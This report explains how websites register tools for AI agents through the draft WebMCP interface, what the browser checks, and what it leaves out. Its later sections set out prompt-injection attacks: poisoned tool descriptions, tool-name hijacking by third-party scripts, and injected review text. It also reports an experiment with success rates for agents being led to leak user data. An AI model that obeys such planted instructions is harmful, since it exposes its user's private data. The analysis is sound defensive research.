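# Review, signing and provenance for the tools that websites offer to AI agents

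## How a website registers a tool for an AI agent

WebMCP is the draft browser interface through which websites offer tools to AI agents. As of December 2026, it has no mechanism for reviewing a tool, signing it or recording its provenance. Several proposals for such mechanisms exist, but most are for software packages, browser extensions and servers that an agent connects to directly.

Review means that someone other than a tool's author inspects the tool before users can reach it. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key approved an exact sequence of bytes. Provenance is a verifiable record of where something came from and how it was made.

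An AI agent is a program that takes actions on a user's behalf, today usually a large language model with supporting software. Most agents that work on websites use the same interface as people. They take a screenshot or read the page's structure, work out what each control does, and imitate clicks and typing. Search Engine Journal noted in August 2026 that small things disrupt this process, such as a new label on a button or a pop-up that gets in the way. With WebMCP, the page instead offers the agent functions to call. Each such function is a *tool*, which the page describes to the agent with a name, an explanation in ordinary language and an input schema (a machine-readable account of the inputs it takes). *Registration* is the call or markup the page uses to make a tool available.

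According to community notes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many web standards, the design grew out of a login problem. The developer Alex Nahas was working with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to connect to tools on servers or on the user's own machine. MCP's specification had adopted OAuth 2.1, a scheme for granting programs access to accounts, but few internal services supported it. People had already signed in to those services in their browsers, so Nahas built a Chrome extension, MCP-B, that let a website expose tools from its own JavaScript and use the existing login. Engineers at Google and Microsoft now edit the draft specification, *WebMCP*, in the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group.

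### The life of one tool

Take an invented shop, Fernhill Lamps, with the host name fernhill.example. A customer has signed in and asks the agent in her browser to put two green desk lamps in her basket. When the page loaded, its code registered a tool for this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
  description: "Put a product in the customer's basket. Does not place an order.",
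  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      productId: { type: "string" },
      quantity: { type: "integer" }
    },
    required: ["productId", "quantity"]
  },
  execute: async ({ productId, quantity }) => {
    await basket.add(productId, quantity);
    return `Basket now holds ${quantity} x ${productId}.`;
  }
});
```

*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) documents this syntax for Chrome as of 16 October 2026. The *tool definition* consists of the name, the description, the schema and any annotations, which are labels such as "read only" that the author attaches. The agent reads this definition but does not receive the function after `execute`, which is the code that runs. It therefore cannot check the code to verify the shop's statement in the description that no order will follow.

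Any script running in the page can make the same call. This includes third-party scripts, which are code the page loads from other companies, such as a chat widget or visitor counter, and which run with the page's own authority. Minutes from the W3C (2026) list protecting tools from such scripts as an issue on the community group's April agenda.

An agent built into the browser then gets the list of the page's tools from the browser, while one that runs in the page or in an extension can call `getTools()`, which returns the available tools in alphabetical order. Each entry contains the tool's name, title, description, schema, annotations and origin, and a reference to the tool's window. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address (here https, fernhill.example and 443), which browsers use to separate one site from another. An agent can learn from the origin that the tool belongs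 to a Fernhill page, but not which script on the page registered it.

The entry that Klepper and Beaufort print has no field for an author, a version number, a signature or a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the hash. To find out whether Fernhill has reworded a description since yesterday, an agent would need its own copy or hash of yesterday's description.

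The list of tools can also change during a single visit. Cloudflare's *WebMCP*, a guide to using such tools in the company's hosted browsers, uses a demonstration hotel site as its example. The site starts with tools for looking up an amenity, searching for a location and viewing a hotel. After a search for Paris, the page shows the results and a new tool for filtering them appears. Later, the agent can call one tool to start a booking and another to complete it, and the second waits until a person presses a button to confirm.

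In the Fernhill example, the language model inside the agent has already found the lamp's product number with the shop's search tool. It now compares the customer's request with the tool descriptions, picks `add_to_basket` and writes the arguments, product "desk-lamp-green" and quantity 2. The choice depends heavily on how the descriptions are worded. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, wrote in October that whether a call succeeds depends on the model, the schema and the natural-language description (*Incubation*, 2026, the public thread of TAG's WebMCP review).

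The browser then runs the shop's function in the page's own context, which, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, includes the user's session and state. Because the customer has logged in, the function effectively runs under her login, and its request to the shop's server carries the same cookies as a click on the "Add to basket" button. A tool that changed her delivery address or ordered with her stored card would have the same access.

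Finally, the function returns its sentence about the basket, and the model reads it and carries on with the task. The model has now read text from the website twice, first in the tool's description and then in its result. Either text could contain a prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. If Fernhill's search tool returned customer reviews along with product numbers, anyone who had written a review could attempt such an attack. Chrome's engineers acknowledged the danger when they proposed a public trial. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026), the notice posted to the Chromium developers' mailing list, warns that prompt injection can make an agent leak sensitive information from its context, and leaves the safeguards to the agents.

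The tool disappears when the customer closes the tab, or earlier if the page withdraws it through an `AbortSignal`, JavaScript's standard way of cancelling something. An agent cannot know that the tool exists until it opens the site, which Chrome for Developers (2026) lists as a limitation. Anyone who wants to inspect Fernhill's tools in advance therefore has no package to download and has to rely on the page's code, which the shop can rewrite between visits.

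A second way of registering tools needs no JavaScript. The author adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form, and the browser builds the definition and the schema from them. With the attribute names that the guide *What Is WebMCP?* gives, Fernhill's order-tracking form might look like this:

```
<form toolname="track_order"
      tooldescription="Look up where a parcel is">
  <input name="order" toolparamdescription="The order number">
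</form>
```

This is the *declarative* version, and the call to `registerTool()` is the *imperative* one. The declarative version is much less finished. Its whole section was still a "TODO" in an April 2026 copy of the specification, and the unofficial guide described it in November as something the group was still exploring. TAG members have asked for the declarative version to be worked out in full before the imperative one ships. They argue that a form limits what a tool can do and tends to be more predictable. Google's engineers reply that much of what sites want to offer, such as filtering a page or adding a layer to a picture, can't easily be expressed as a form.

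### WebMCP and MCP

WebMCP covers only tool registration. Despite its name, it does not use the MCP protocol and is not a version of it. Its tools have the same structure as MCP tools, and the draft specification compares a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the browser. In October the TAG asked whether there was still time to rename WebMCP to something like "Tools".

The difference that matters for trust is who decides to let a tool in, and when. Before an agent can use an MCP server, someone has to add that server to the agent's settings. In Cloudflare's guide, for example, the reader configures a client such as Claude Desktop or Cursor before an agent can control a browser through MCP. People may do this carelessly, but the step gives a user or an IT department a chance to inspect the server and reject it. After that, the server is known to them and offers its tools whether or not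 a web page is open.

With WebMCP, nobody chooses the supplier of the tools. The Fernhill customer opened a page to buy a lamp, and the page supplied the tools. An advertisement could have brought her there, or the agent could have found the page on its own while comparing prices. Many of the MCP proposals rely on a check at the moment of connection, and WebMCP has no obvious point at which to run one.

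WebMCP's designers leave much of the security work to others. Dominic Farolino of Google defended this at a meeting with TAG members in early August 2026, arguing that most of the risks come from agents using the web at all. Even without WebMCP, an agent filling in an ordinary form can mix up data from two sites or type personal details into the wrong one. No browser interface can stop an agent from reading a user's email and carrying the contents elsewhere, so he thinks protection has to come from a different layer. Matthew Atkinson, one of the TAG's reviewers, agreed that agents already carry these risks, but said that a new web platform feature should improve on the present state and that adding one with unresolved security and privacy problems makes things worse.

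Farolino is surely right about an agent that mishandles data it already holds, but his argument is weaker for tool definitions. WebMCP gives pages a regular channel for text meant for models, though pages could always hide text from people. The TAG also noted in its October comment that users might not know which tools a page has without asking the agent.

### Where WebMCP stood in December 2026

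WebMCP is a community group's draft report. It is not a W3C standard or on the W3C standards track, and it has changed quickly. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) describes the changes up to September. The group removed two functions in March, replaced a third some weeks later, and moved the whole interface from the browser's `navigator` object to `document`. Examples from the spring that begin with `navigator.modelContext` are out of date.

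Chrome offers WebMCP in an origin trial, in which sites sign up to test an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Mike Taylor approved the trial for the Chromium project on 18 May, for Chrome versions 149 to 156 inclusive, and Chrome for Developers announced it on 9 June. The approved request listed version 157 as the estimated general release, but there appears to have been no public decision since, either to release WebMCP or to extend the trial. On 26 October the TAG was still listing concerns to address "before WebMCP ships". It had not finished its review, partly because WebMCP is connected to wider questions about agents that browse the web, and it noted that the delay would let it consider an updated position from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

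Few programs can call these tools so far. The unofficial guide's list, checked on 5 November 2026, marks only the ChatGPT desktop app as "supported" without qualification. The feature works in the app's built-in browser but, according to Search Engine Journal, not when ChatGPT operates Chrome. Brave has experimental support in its assistant Leo, and Meta plans support for its Ray-Ban Display glasses, off by default. Edge has had its own trial since version 150, and Microsoft's sign-up page, *WebMCP*, gave the trial's expiry date as 17 November 2026. In May, Google promised in Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) that Gemini in Chrome would "soon" support WebMCP, but the November list does not include Gemini. It also includes no working versions for Firefox or Safari. In August, Search Engine Journal described Mozilla's position as neutral and reported that WebKit,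 the project behind Safari's engine, opposed the proposal.

Farolino wrote in the TAG's thread on 6 August that developers in the Chrome trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times. This is a count of calls to `registerTool()`, not of distinct tools. A page makes the calls again each time it loads, so if Fernhill registers ten tools per page, 17.2 million page views would produce the entire total. A few large platforms could account for most of the calls; Shopify alone offers ten tools on each storefront that uses its Liquid templates.

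The declarative count is less certain. Farolino's comment puts it at about 20,000, but the minutes of that week's meeting record him as reporting "a couple million", a hundred times as many. The written figure is probably the better one, because the minute-taker marked the next words, on the other registrations, as missed and may have attached the number to the wrong kind. Neither source includes the underlying data. A registration also does not mean that any agent used the tool. In August, Search Engine Journal looked through OpenAI's and Shopify's material for numbers of tool calls, completed tasks or purchases and found none.

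## What is checked at registration, and what is not

When Fernhill's page calls `registerTool()`, the browser runs a few checks and, if the call passes, adds the tool to the page's list. The checks cover where the call comes from and whether the data has the right form, but not what the tool does.

A site needs no approval before it registers tools. In the notice proposing Chrome's trial, Chromium engineers wrote that there are "no activation requirements to register WebMCP tools". Chromium's template uses the heading "Activation" for obstacles to adoption, so they probably weren't making a point about security. But the statement is also true of security, because registration doesn't require a click or prompt the user. For now, a site does have to sign up for the trial, though that requirement would end if WebMCP became a regular feature.

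An April 2026 copy of the draft specification, *WebMCP*, lists 13 registration steps. By 21 May the draft had 20, mainly because the editors had added a policy for embedded frames, a way to share tools with other origins and a second annotation. The group has since revised the draft, and MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) dates one edition to 26 August. Chrome's documentation, updated in September and October, still describes only the same kinds of check.

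| Check | What the browser tests | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | The page came over HTTPS or an equally protected route | Nobody on the network altered the page on its way |
| Domain | The site's certificate matches its host name | The server answers for whoever controls fernhill.example |
| Active page | The page is live in its tab or frame | The tool belongs to a page that is open now |
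| "tools" policy | This page or frame may register tools | The main page has not shut the frame out |
| Name and description | The name is unique on the page and has 1 to 128 permitted characters; the description is not empty | An agent can refer to the tool without confusion |
| Schema | The browser can convert the schema to JSON text | The browser can pass the schema on as text |
| `exposedTo` | Each origin on the list is valid and secure | Which other sites' pages may find and call the tool |

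The browser checks the connection and the certificate when it loads the page, and runs the table's other checks on each call. A certificate authority issues a certificate to anyone who shows that they control a domain name, and doesn't have to check what the applicant sells. A fraudster who buys fernhill-lamps.example can therefore get a certificate as valid as Fernhill's. The tools on the fraudster's page would pass every check, as would tools that an intruder had planted on Fernhill's real server.

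Registration involves few checks on form. According to the summary in the May text of *WebMCP*, an invalid schema causes an error, but the detailed steps only convert the schema to text and fail if that is impossible, for instance because an object refers to itself. Under those steps, a schema that misspelled a quantity's type as "intger" would pass. The description can be any length and contain anything. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters, but this is advice for authors who want to stay within agents' limits.

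Permissions Policy lets a page decide which browser features its embedded frames may use. The "tools" policy is set to `self` by default, so only Fernhill's page and frames from Fernhill's own origin can register tools. If the page shows an advertisement in a frame from another origin, the advertisement cannot register a tool unless Fernhill has written `allow="tools"` into the frame's markup. The policy does not restrict third-party scripts that Fernhill loads directly into its page.

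Both sides must opt in before a tool can be shared between origins. Suppose a payment company's frame on the Fernhill page offers a tool for splitting a bill. The company must list Fernhill's origin in `exposedTo`, and an agent running in Fernhill's page must name the company's origin in the `fromOrigins` option when it requests tools. Chrome for Developers tells developers to share tools only with origins they trust, because even a read-only tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` reveals information about the user.

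All this protects the tool's owner from unwelcome callers but does little to protect an agent from an unwelcome tool. It may not even apply to the agent built into the browser. In the May text, that agent collects the tools of every frame when it examines a page, and no step compares them with the `exposedTo` lists. The editors expect browsers to tell the model which origin each tool came from, but they say so in a non-binding section and don't specify the format.

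### What the checks leave out

The browser's record of `add_to_basket` has no field for a review result, and the registration steps don't contact any outside service that could supply one. The customer's agent may be the first party other than Fernhill to read the description, while she is shopping.

The tool definition also has no signature, and HTTPS is not a substitute for one. HTTPS lets the browser verify that the page arrived intact from fernhill.example, but only for that connection. If the agent saved the tool definition and passed it to a security firm, the firm would have to rely on the agent's claim that Fernhill had written it. The browser also cannot verify the publisher's identity beyond the origin.

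The browser keeps no history of a tool's registrations either. While `add_to_basket` is registered, a second attempt to register that name fails, which prevents one script from quietly overwriting another's tool. The page can still withdraw the tool and register the name again a second later with a different description. In the May text, the browser then fires a `toolchange` event, which notifies the page's frames that the list of tools has changed but doesn't include the old description.

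The most serious omission is that the registration steps do not compare a tool's description with its behaviour. According to the proposal's own security material, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Tom Jones quoted this sentence on a W3C security list in November 2025. He feared that an agent could order goods for itself on his credit card, and asked for a separate layer to test the intent against the results.

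Checking that a tool's description matches its function would be hard to build into registration. The browser has both, but the description is in ordinary language and the function may only send a request to Fernhill's server. The browser can't see from the page whether the server then fills a basket or places an order, so it could not confirm the words "Does not place an order" even if it read every line of Fernhill's JavaScript.

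Some writing about WebMCP implies stronger checks than these. TinyFish's *the honest version we built for machines* states that "Declared tools must behave as described." It is fair to ask this of site owners, but the browser does not enforce it. The browser also does not verify tools against a stored hash, since the registration steps never compute one.

Confirmation prompts are also optional. Klepper and Beaufort write in Chrome's documentation that one annotation allows agents and browsers to "enforce mandatory user confirmation prompts". This means an agent may make prompts mandatory for its own users, but neither the documentation nor the May draft requires it to. A tool can also ask for the user's input while it runs, through a function whose steps were still a "TODO" in May. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of 11 June, records the group discussing a replacement for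 that function. In either version, the tool's author decides whether to call the function, and a dishonest author would leave it out.

### Annotations are the author's word

Klepper and Beaufort list four annotations. Each is either true or false, and counts as false if the author leaves it out:

- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only reads information and changes nothing.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks output that the author does not vouch for, such as customer reviews.
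- `consequentialHint` marks a tool with serious or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight or transferring money.
- `debugging`, available from Chrome 156, marks a tool meant for developers, so that ordinary agents can ignore it.

The browser copies these values without testing them. If Fernhill set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that empties the basket, the agent would still receive the tool marked as read-only.

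The labels are useful when a tool's author is honest. Fernhill knows that its search results include reviews written by strangers, but the browser can't tell. By labelling the output untrusted, Fernhill lets an agent handle the text with more care. A fraudulent shop gains from calling a tool read-only, because agents may then skip a confirmation. It has much less to gain from warning that a tool is consequential or that its output is untrusted. An agent can therefore usually trust these warnings, but should give little weight to reassuring labels such as read-only.

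Chrome for Developers gives agent builders less strict advice, telling them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. This is a sensible default, but an untrusted site can override it by declaring its own tool read-only.

The defaults cause a different problem. Agents treat a tool cautiously if its author leaves out `readOnlyHint`, but less cautiously if the author leaves out `untrustedContentHint` or `consequentialHint`, and they cannot tell whether the author decided the hint didn't apply or forgot to set it. Chrome's guidance on output is inconsistent. It advises agents to fence off results that carry the untrusted label, yet its sample instruction for the model classifies everything that WebMCP returns as "strictly untrusted". The sample is the better rule because it works even when the author has forgotten the label or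 lied.

WebMCP's supporters don't claim that annotations are a control. Sarah Drasner, arguing for the proposal at its August meeting with the W3C TAG, said that a safeguard such as the read-only hint still relies on the agent to act on it properly, according to the TAG's minutes. One of Chrome's two demonstration extensions "always trusts WebMCP annotations" so that developers can see what difference they make, according to Chrome for Developers. That setting would be a mistake in an agent that handled real purchases.

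### Where the remedy belongs

The argument for letting sites register tools without review is that the web already works this way. Anyone can publish a page, and browsers run its code without checking whether anyone has reviewed it. A WebMCP tool gives that code no new power over the customer's account. Fernhill could already label a button "Add to basket" and have it place an order, and no browser checks button labels against what the buttons do.

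Dominic Farolino builds on the same fact to argue that agents face most of these risks on ordinary pages and need protection at another layer. Drasner went further in August. She said that agents already scrape web pages and attackers already plant instructions in them, so the useful comparison is between outcomes with and without WebMCP, and she expects them to be better with it. Idan Levin, whose company publishes a WebMCP benchmark, gave a reason in the TAG's thread, saying that an agent that has to interpret a page itself reads a lot of untrusted text, whereas a dedicated interface provides one clear place to control and monitor what the agent does.

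Drasner's comparison is the right one to make, but the evidence in the thread doesn't settle it. Farolino and Levin cite figures for cost, speed and completed tasks. Neither gives figures for safety, which would show how often a hostile site misleads an agent through its tools and how often the same site does so through its visible page.

Lola Odelola of the TAG, who chaired the August meeting, objected to the premise. She said the W3C shouldn't standardise an industry practice merely because it exists, and that users come first when a feature helps a site's author but puts users' security at risk. Matthew Atkinson wants new features to improve on the current web. He had also told colleagues in July that he didn't want to push developers towards something less safe, and that he favoured working with the proposal's supporters.

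Another objection is that users cannot see tools being registered. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, in notes that do not represent a W3C consensus, contrasts tools with cameras, microphones and location data, for which the browser asks permission first. A site can register any number of tools as soon as someone visits, and in the design the notes describe, nothing on the screen shows it. This weakens the comparison with a dishonest button. A person who presses a button has read its label and may notice an order confirmation appear. A tool's description goes to the agent, and the user may never learn what was in it.

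Chrome recommends that an agent limit the sites it may deal with during a task, scan tool descriptions for planted instructions before any tool runs, and use a "critic", a second model that compares the planned call with the user's request. These measures could stop a tool whose description tells the agent to hand over the customer's email, but they are much weaker against a description that lies about what the tool does. If `add_to_basket` secretly places orders, the scanner finds no planted instructions, and the critic finds that the call for two lamps matches the user's request. The agent might notice the order afterwards, but the shop would already have charged the card.

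### The positions of other browser makers and W3C reviewers

WebKit's team came out against WebMCP on 11 June 2026, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) names Mike Wyrzykowski as the writer of the comment. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, Wyrzykowski points out that the agent still picks a tool by its name and description, which are "ambiguous and unverifiable", and cites the draft's admission about declared intent. He would rather sites improved their HTML and ARIA, the markup that screen readers and other assistive technology rely on, so that people and agents work from the same description.

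Better markup would put descriptions in front of more readers, but the descriptions could still be false, since browsers don't verify HTML labels either. A shop that mislabels a visible button misleads its human customers along with their agents, and some of those customers will complain. This modest safeguard fails for any text that a page hides. After WebKit's comment, the proposal's author at Google asked whether a version limited to HTML forms would satisfy the WebKit team, and what changes might make the JavaScript version acceptable. Both questions were still open in mid-June.

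Mozilla's position is less clear, because the later reports of it come from the proposal's side. In June a Mozilla reviewer suggested "neutral". Farolino (2026) wrote on 6 August that Mozilla supported the imperative API in particular, though it had opinions on the details. On 9 October he described work with Mozilla on the changes needed "to gain their support", which suggests that this support was not yet secure. Mozilla appears not to have issued a revised position by early December, and nothing in Farolino's account suggests that it has asked for review or signatures.

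At a TAG meeting in the week of 21 September, Odelola reported that Nick Doty, who chairs the W3C's privacy interest group, had opened several issues on the WebMCP proposal. One, number 313, states that WebMCP's developers have provided no mitigations for some of the security and privacy problems. Such an issue is a reviewer's comment, not a formal decision. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of 20 August, recorded no official response from the privacy group at that point, but did record that a draft threat model, a structured list of possible attacks on WebMCP, was in circulation. Farolino said at that meeting that some critics were confusing WebMCP's risks with those of other features, and that he hoped the threat model would separate them.

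Marcos Cáceres, one of the TAG's reviewers, told the September meeting that WebMCP's permission layer was still missing and that the people working on it knew this. His criticism and WebKit's should not count as independent, because in July he referred to what he had said in the WebKit position.

In its interim comment of 26 October, the TAG warns about descriptions that only agents see, but it does not ask for review before registration, signatures or a test of whether a tool does what its description says. It plans to cover security, privacy and the delegation of identity in agent browsing in a separate document, which it considers relevant to WebMCP too. In doing so, the TAG partly accepts Farolino's view that the problem is wider than his API.

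The final review may not lead to many changes either. The TAG's reviews are advisory, and in the week of 12 October Christian Liebel, who was drafting this review, proposed the label "concerns — non blocking". Cáceres recalled that another group had once noticed the word "satisfied" in the TAG's verdict and ignored the accompanying concerns. On 24 November the interim comment was still the latest entry in the public thread.

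## Five ways a registered tool can mislead an agent

A tool can pass all of the browser's checks and still mislead an agent. Its definition may contain a hidden instruction or a false description. A third-party script may have registered it, or the site may have changed it since someone approved it. Or the tool's definition may be accurate, but the tool may return text in which a stranger has planted instructions. No single check covers all five failures, because some depend on who wrote the tool, some on whether it has changed, and others on what it does.

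Victor Huang of Microsoft, who also wrote the W3C group's first document on security and privacy, describes several of these failures in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a threat analysis in slides dated 10 November 2025. Huang first notes that an agent may inherit the user's identity from the browser, hold information such as her browsing history and payment details, and draw on context from several websites. A misled agent at Fernhill Lamps could therefore leak information that the customer never gave to Fernhill.

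In December 2025 Huang told the group that it had identified 70 to 80% of the threats. The group still had no formal threat model on 14 May 2026, when Johann Hofmann of Google suggested moving Huang's document into the specification as a starting point (W3C minutes, 2026). By 25 June the group had approved security and privacy considerations for outside review.

### Hidden instructions and false descriptions

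Suppose Fernhill offers a tool for checking whether a lamp is in stock, and the tool's description includes an order to pass along the customer's home address. This order is a hidden instruction, and MCP developers call the technique tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a paper on automating such attacks, credits Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer with first revealing how serious it was for MCP. Huang gives the example of a weather tool with a demand for the user's location in its name. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that a site can also hide instructions in a tool's parameters.

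The agent doesn't have to call the tool for this to work, because the model reads the definitions while deciding what to do. According to the W3C minutes, Khushal Sagar told the group in June that Gemini in Chrome sends the model all the tools at every planning turn. An instruction in the stock checker's definition can therefore affect how the agent uses Fernhill's other tools. According to *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on how researchers test agent security, the attack in *MCP-ITP* uses a poisoned tool's description to steer the agent's use of a legitimate tool with greater privileges, and the agent never needs to call the poisoned tool.

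To catch a hidden instruction, a reviewer or scanner has to read the definition and recognise what the text could make a model do. Knowing that Fernhill wrote the text doesn't help if Fernhill is dishonest, and proof that the text is unchanged doesn't help if the instruction was there from the start.

A false description misstates what a tool does, without containing such an order. Huang's example is a shopping tool called `finalizeCart`, a name that could mean "review the cart" or "complete the purchase". If the customer only wanted to look at her cart and the agent buys everything in it, the shop can blame the agent for misreading the name. Huang asks whether sites should instead have to make their names and descriptions unambiguous and test them with different agents and languages. According to a footnote on his slide, this was "noted to not really be a security concern".

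The footnote is reasonable for an honest misunderstanding, but the same tool is a security problem if the shop wrote it to charge the card and describes it as a way to view the cart. An ambiguous name even gives a dishonest shop an excuse. The agent relies on the description, as it must to use any tool. As with `add_to_basket`, a check would have to establish what the tool does when it runs, not only review its text.

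### Another author or a later version

Fernhill's pages also load a chat widget from another company. An intruder who changes the widget's code can make it register its own `add_to_basket` before Fernhill does, or add a tool that claims to verify delivery addresses. This is third-party registration. The intruder can copy Fernhill's definition word for word, so reading it may reveal nothing, and the browser reports Fernhill's origin whoever registered the tool. The agent needs to know who wrote the tool and whom Fernhill has authorised, since Fernhill might have asked the widget company to supply one.

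A tool can change after it has been reviewed, even if its author stays the same. For example, a security firm might inspect Fernhill's order-tracking tool on Monday and approve it. On Tuesday, Fernhill could withdraw the tool and register the same name with a new description. The new description may be harmless, but the firm hasn't approved it, and an agent can discover the change only by comparing the two versions. Huang raised this problem in December 2025, saying, according to the W3C minutes, that sites mainly supply tools dynamically, with "no way for tools to be checked".

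Sites have good reasons to change their tools. At the June meeting, the group discussed a music player with a tool for removing songs from the queue, which is useless while the queue is empty. Dominic Farolino pointed out that the site could already withdraw the tool and register it again when needed. The group resolved to sketch a way of updating the parts of a tool that the model doesn't see, and to leave the visible parts alone until agent makers show that they need more.

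This would suit developers, because the model could keep working from the same definition. But it would also let Fernhill replace the function behind `add_to_basket` without changing the description. If an agent had stored a hash of the approved definition, the hash would still match. Fernhill can already do much the same by changing the code on its server. A claim that a tool is "unchanged" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the claim covers the definition, the page's code or the server.

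Real attacks may combine several failures. If the chat widget replaces an approved tool with one that has a false description, an agent could in principle catch it in any of three ways: learning who registered the tool, comparing it with the approved version, or finding out what it does. If Fernhill itself had published the false description from the start, only the third could catch it.

### Contaminated output

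Now suppose that Fernhill wrote its search tool, nobody has changed it, and it returns products with their customer reviews, as its description says. But one reviewer has included instructions for AI agents in a review of a lamp, and the tool passes them to the model.

Chrome for Developers calls this a contaminated output. Huang lists it as output injection and includes cases in which the site itself plants the instructions. An honest site is harder for a registration check, because nothing is wrong with the tool itself. The browser registers the search tool when the page loads, and the reviewer might post the comment ten minutes later. The tool's output also depends on what the agent searches for. Someone who read all of Fernhill's code and tested the tool for a week still couldn't inspect a comment posted afterward.

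Registration can at most provide a warning such as `untrustedContentHint`, which doesn't identify which returned comment is malicious. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that trust labels assigned at registration barely reduced successful attacks through returned text, from 42 of 80 runs to 38. Something has to examine each call's output before it reaches a model that can act on it.

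It isn't clear whether hidden instructions or contaminated outputs are the greater danger. *MCP-ITP* reports that earlier injection methods become much less effective when attackers move the instructions from a tool's results to its description. But in the *WebMCP-Phalanx* test, 69 of 80 undefended attacks succeeded through descriptions. The attacks and set-ups differed, so neither result supports a general ranking.

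### Personal data through a tool's inputs

A tool can also openly collect data it doesn't need. In an early example from the WebMCP proposal, an agent was shopping for a dress. The user hadn't given her size, but the agent had it from stored personal information and could convert it into European units for the shop. Huang points out that a shop could exploit this. A dress search that takes a size and a price is harmless, but the shop could add inputs for age, location and whether the customer is pregnant. The agent might fill them all in, and the shop could build a profile of a visitor who had never identified herself.

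Huang calls this fingerprinting through over-parametrisation, or more simply, excessive parameters. Unlike with a false description, the schema openly lists the inputs, and the tool may return exactly the dresses described. Fernhill might have a reason to ask how large a room is before recommending a lamp, but it has little reason to ask how many children sleep there. Someone who reads the schema can spot the extra question before any agent calls the tool. The browser doesn't assess whether the task justifies the question.

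Ordinary web forms can include intrusive questions too, but a person filling one in sees them and can stop. An agent may answer without showing the user the question or the answer. Chrome for Developers therefore advises agents to put personal data into a tool's inputs only when the tool strictly needs it. This would stop an agent from telling a dress search tool that the user is pregnant when it didn't need to know. The advice would help less if the shop marked a pregnancy field as required, because the agent would then have to judge whether the shop really needs the answer.

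Huang also considered attacks in the opposite direction, where someone uses a tool's inputs to plant instructions for an AI system on the site. In December he doubted that these were a concern for WebMCP. Hofmann wanted to leave them out of the threat model, though he thought a note in the specification could help. In such an attack, the site is the target and its tools may work as described.

### A test of mid-session tool injection

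The most detailed experiment on misleading WebMCP tools is in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, published in June 2026 by Lee, Chang and colleagues at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. They studied what they call mid-session tool injection. The attacker controls a third-party script on an otherwise honest page, perhaps by breaking into an advertising company's code, and uses it to alter the tools that the agent sees. The attacker wants the agent to call a malicious tool and include sensitive data in the call, preferably while the user's task appears to go normally.

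The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. Each task required three legitimate tools in a fixed order.

In some attacks, the script withdrew a legitimate tool and registered a malicious one under its name, or took the name before the site could register it. In others, the script added a malicious tool described as a compulsory step in the task. One version padded this description to 1,203 words with text about compliance rules, and another combined a manipulated set of tools with a misleading description. For comparison, the researchers also added a tool with a neutral name and description.

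| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a legitimate tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Took a tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Put an instruction in the description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put it in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined both methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |
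| Added a neutral tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The columns for the models and their average give the share of runs in which the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker's server. Each malicious call sent the data immediately, so the leakage rate is the same as the rate of malicious calls and is not independent evidence of harm. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* raises a related problem in MCP research, where an experiment can be fully reproducible and still report an outcome that partly follows from how the researchers labelled the attack.

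The attacks on tool names succeeded almost every time, and a better model alone probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent picked the right name for the job but that name now belonged to the wrong tool. These attacks usually stopped the user's task at its first step, which a user would probably notice. Lee and colleagues attribute the early stops to the way they wrote the malicious tools. An attacker who knew the original tool could return a convincing success message, and more tasks would probably finish.

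The attacks through descriptions succeeded less often but were harder to notice. Agents completed 81% of tasks when the description contained an instruction, the same share as when the extra tool was neutral and the agents ignored it. Someone who judged the agent by its results would have had no reason to suspect a leak. Lee and colleagues didn't test this on people, so it isn't known how many users would notice other signs.

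Models differed greatly in how they handled descriptions. Claude completed the legitimate sequence in all 40 of its runs with the very long description and never called the malicious tool, while Gemini leaked data in 72% of its runs. The ordinary description attack succeeded against the newer models 59% of the time on average, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improvement came from Claude, whose rate dropped from 75% to 38%, while the rate for OpenAI's model rose from 72% to 78%.

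#### Doubts about the details

The evidence that an attacker can replace a tool mid-session is weaker than the 94% suggests. In a separate timing test, the attack always worked if the script replaced the tool before the agent started, and never worked if it did so after the agent had fetched the list of tools. Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement must come before the tool's first call. But two of the timings that failed also came before any call, and in the main experiment the script waited for a trigger during the task. The paper doesn't really reconcile these results. They are better evidence for the danger of a page that has bad tools from the start than for the danger of a sudden swap.

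For the description attacks, the success rate fell more gradually as the malicious tool appeared later. The ordinary version succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before the agent held any sensitive data, 62% when it appeared afterwards, and 28% when it appeared just before the last step.

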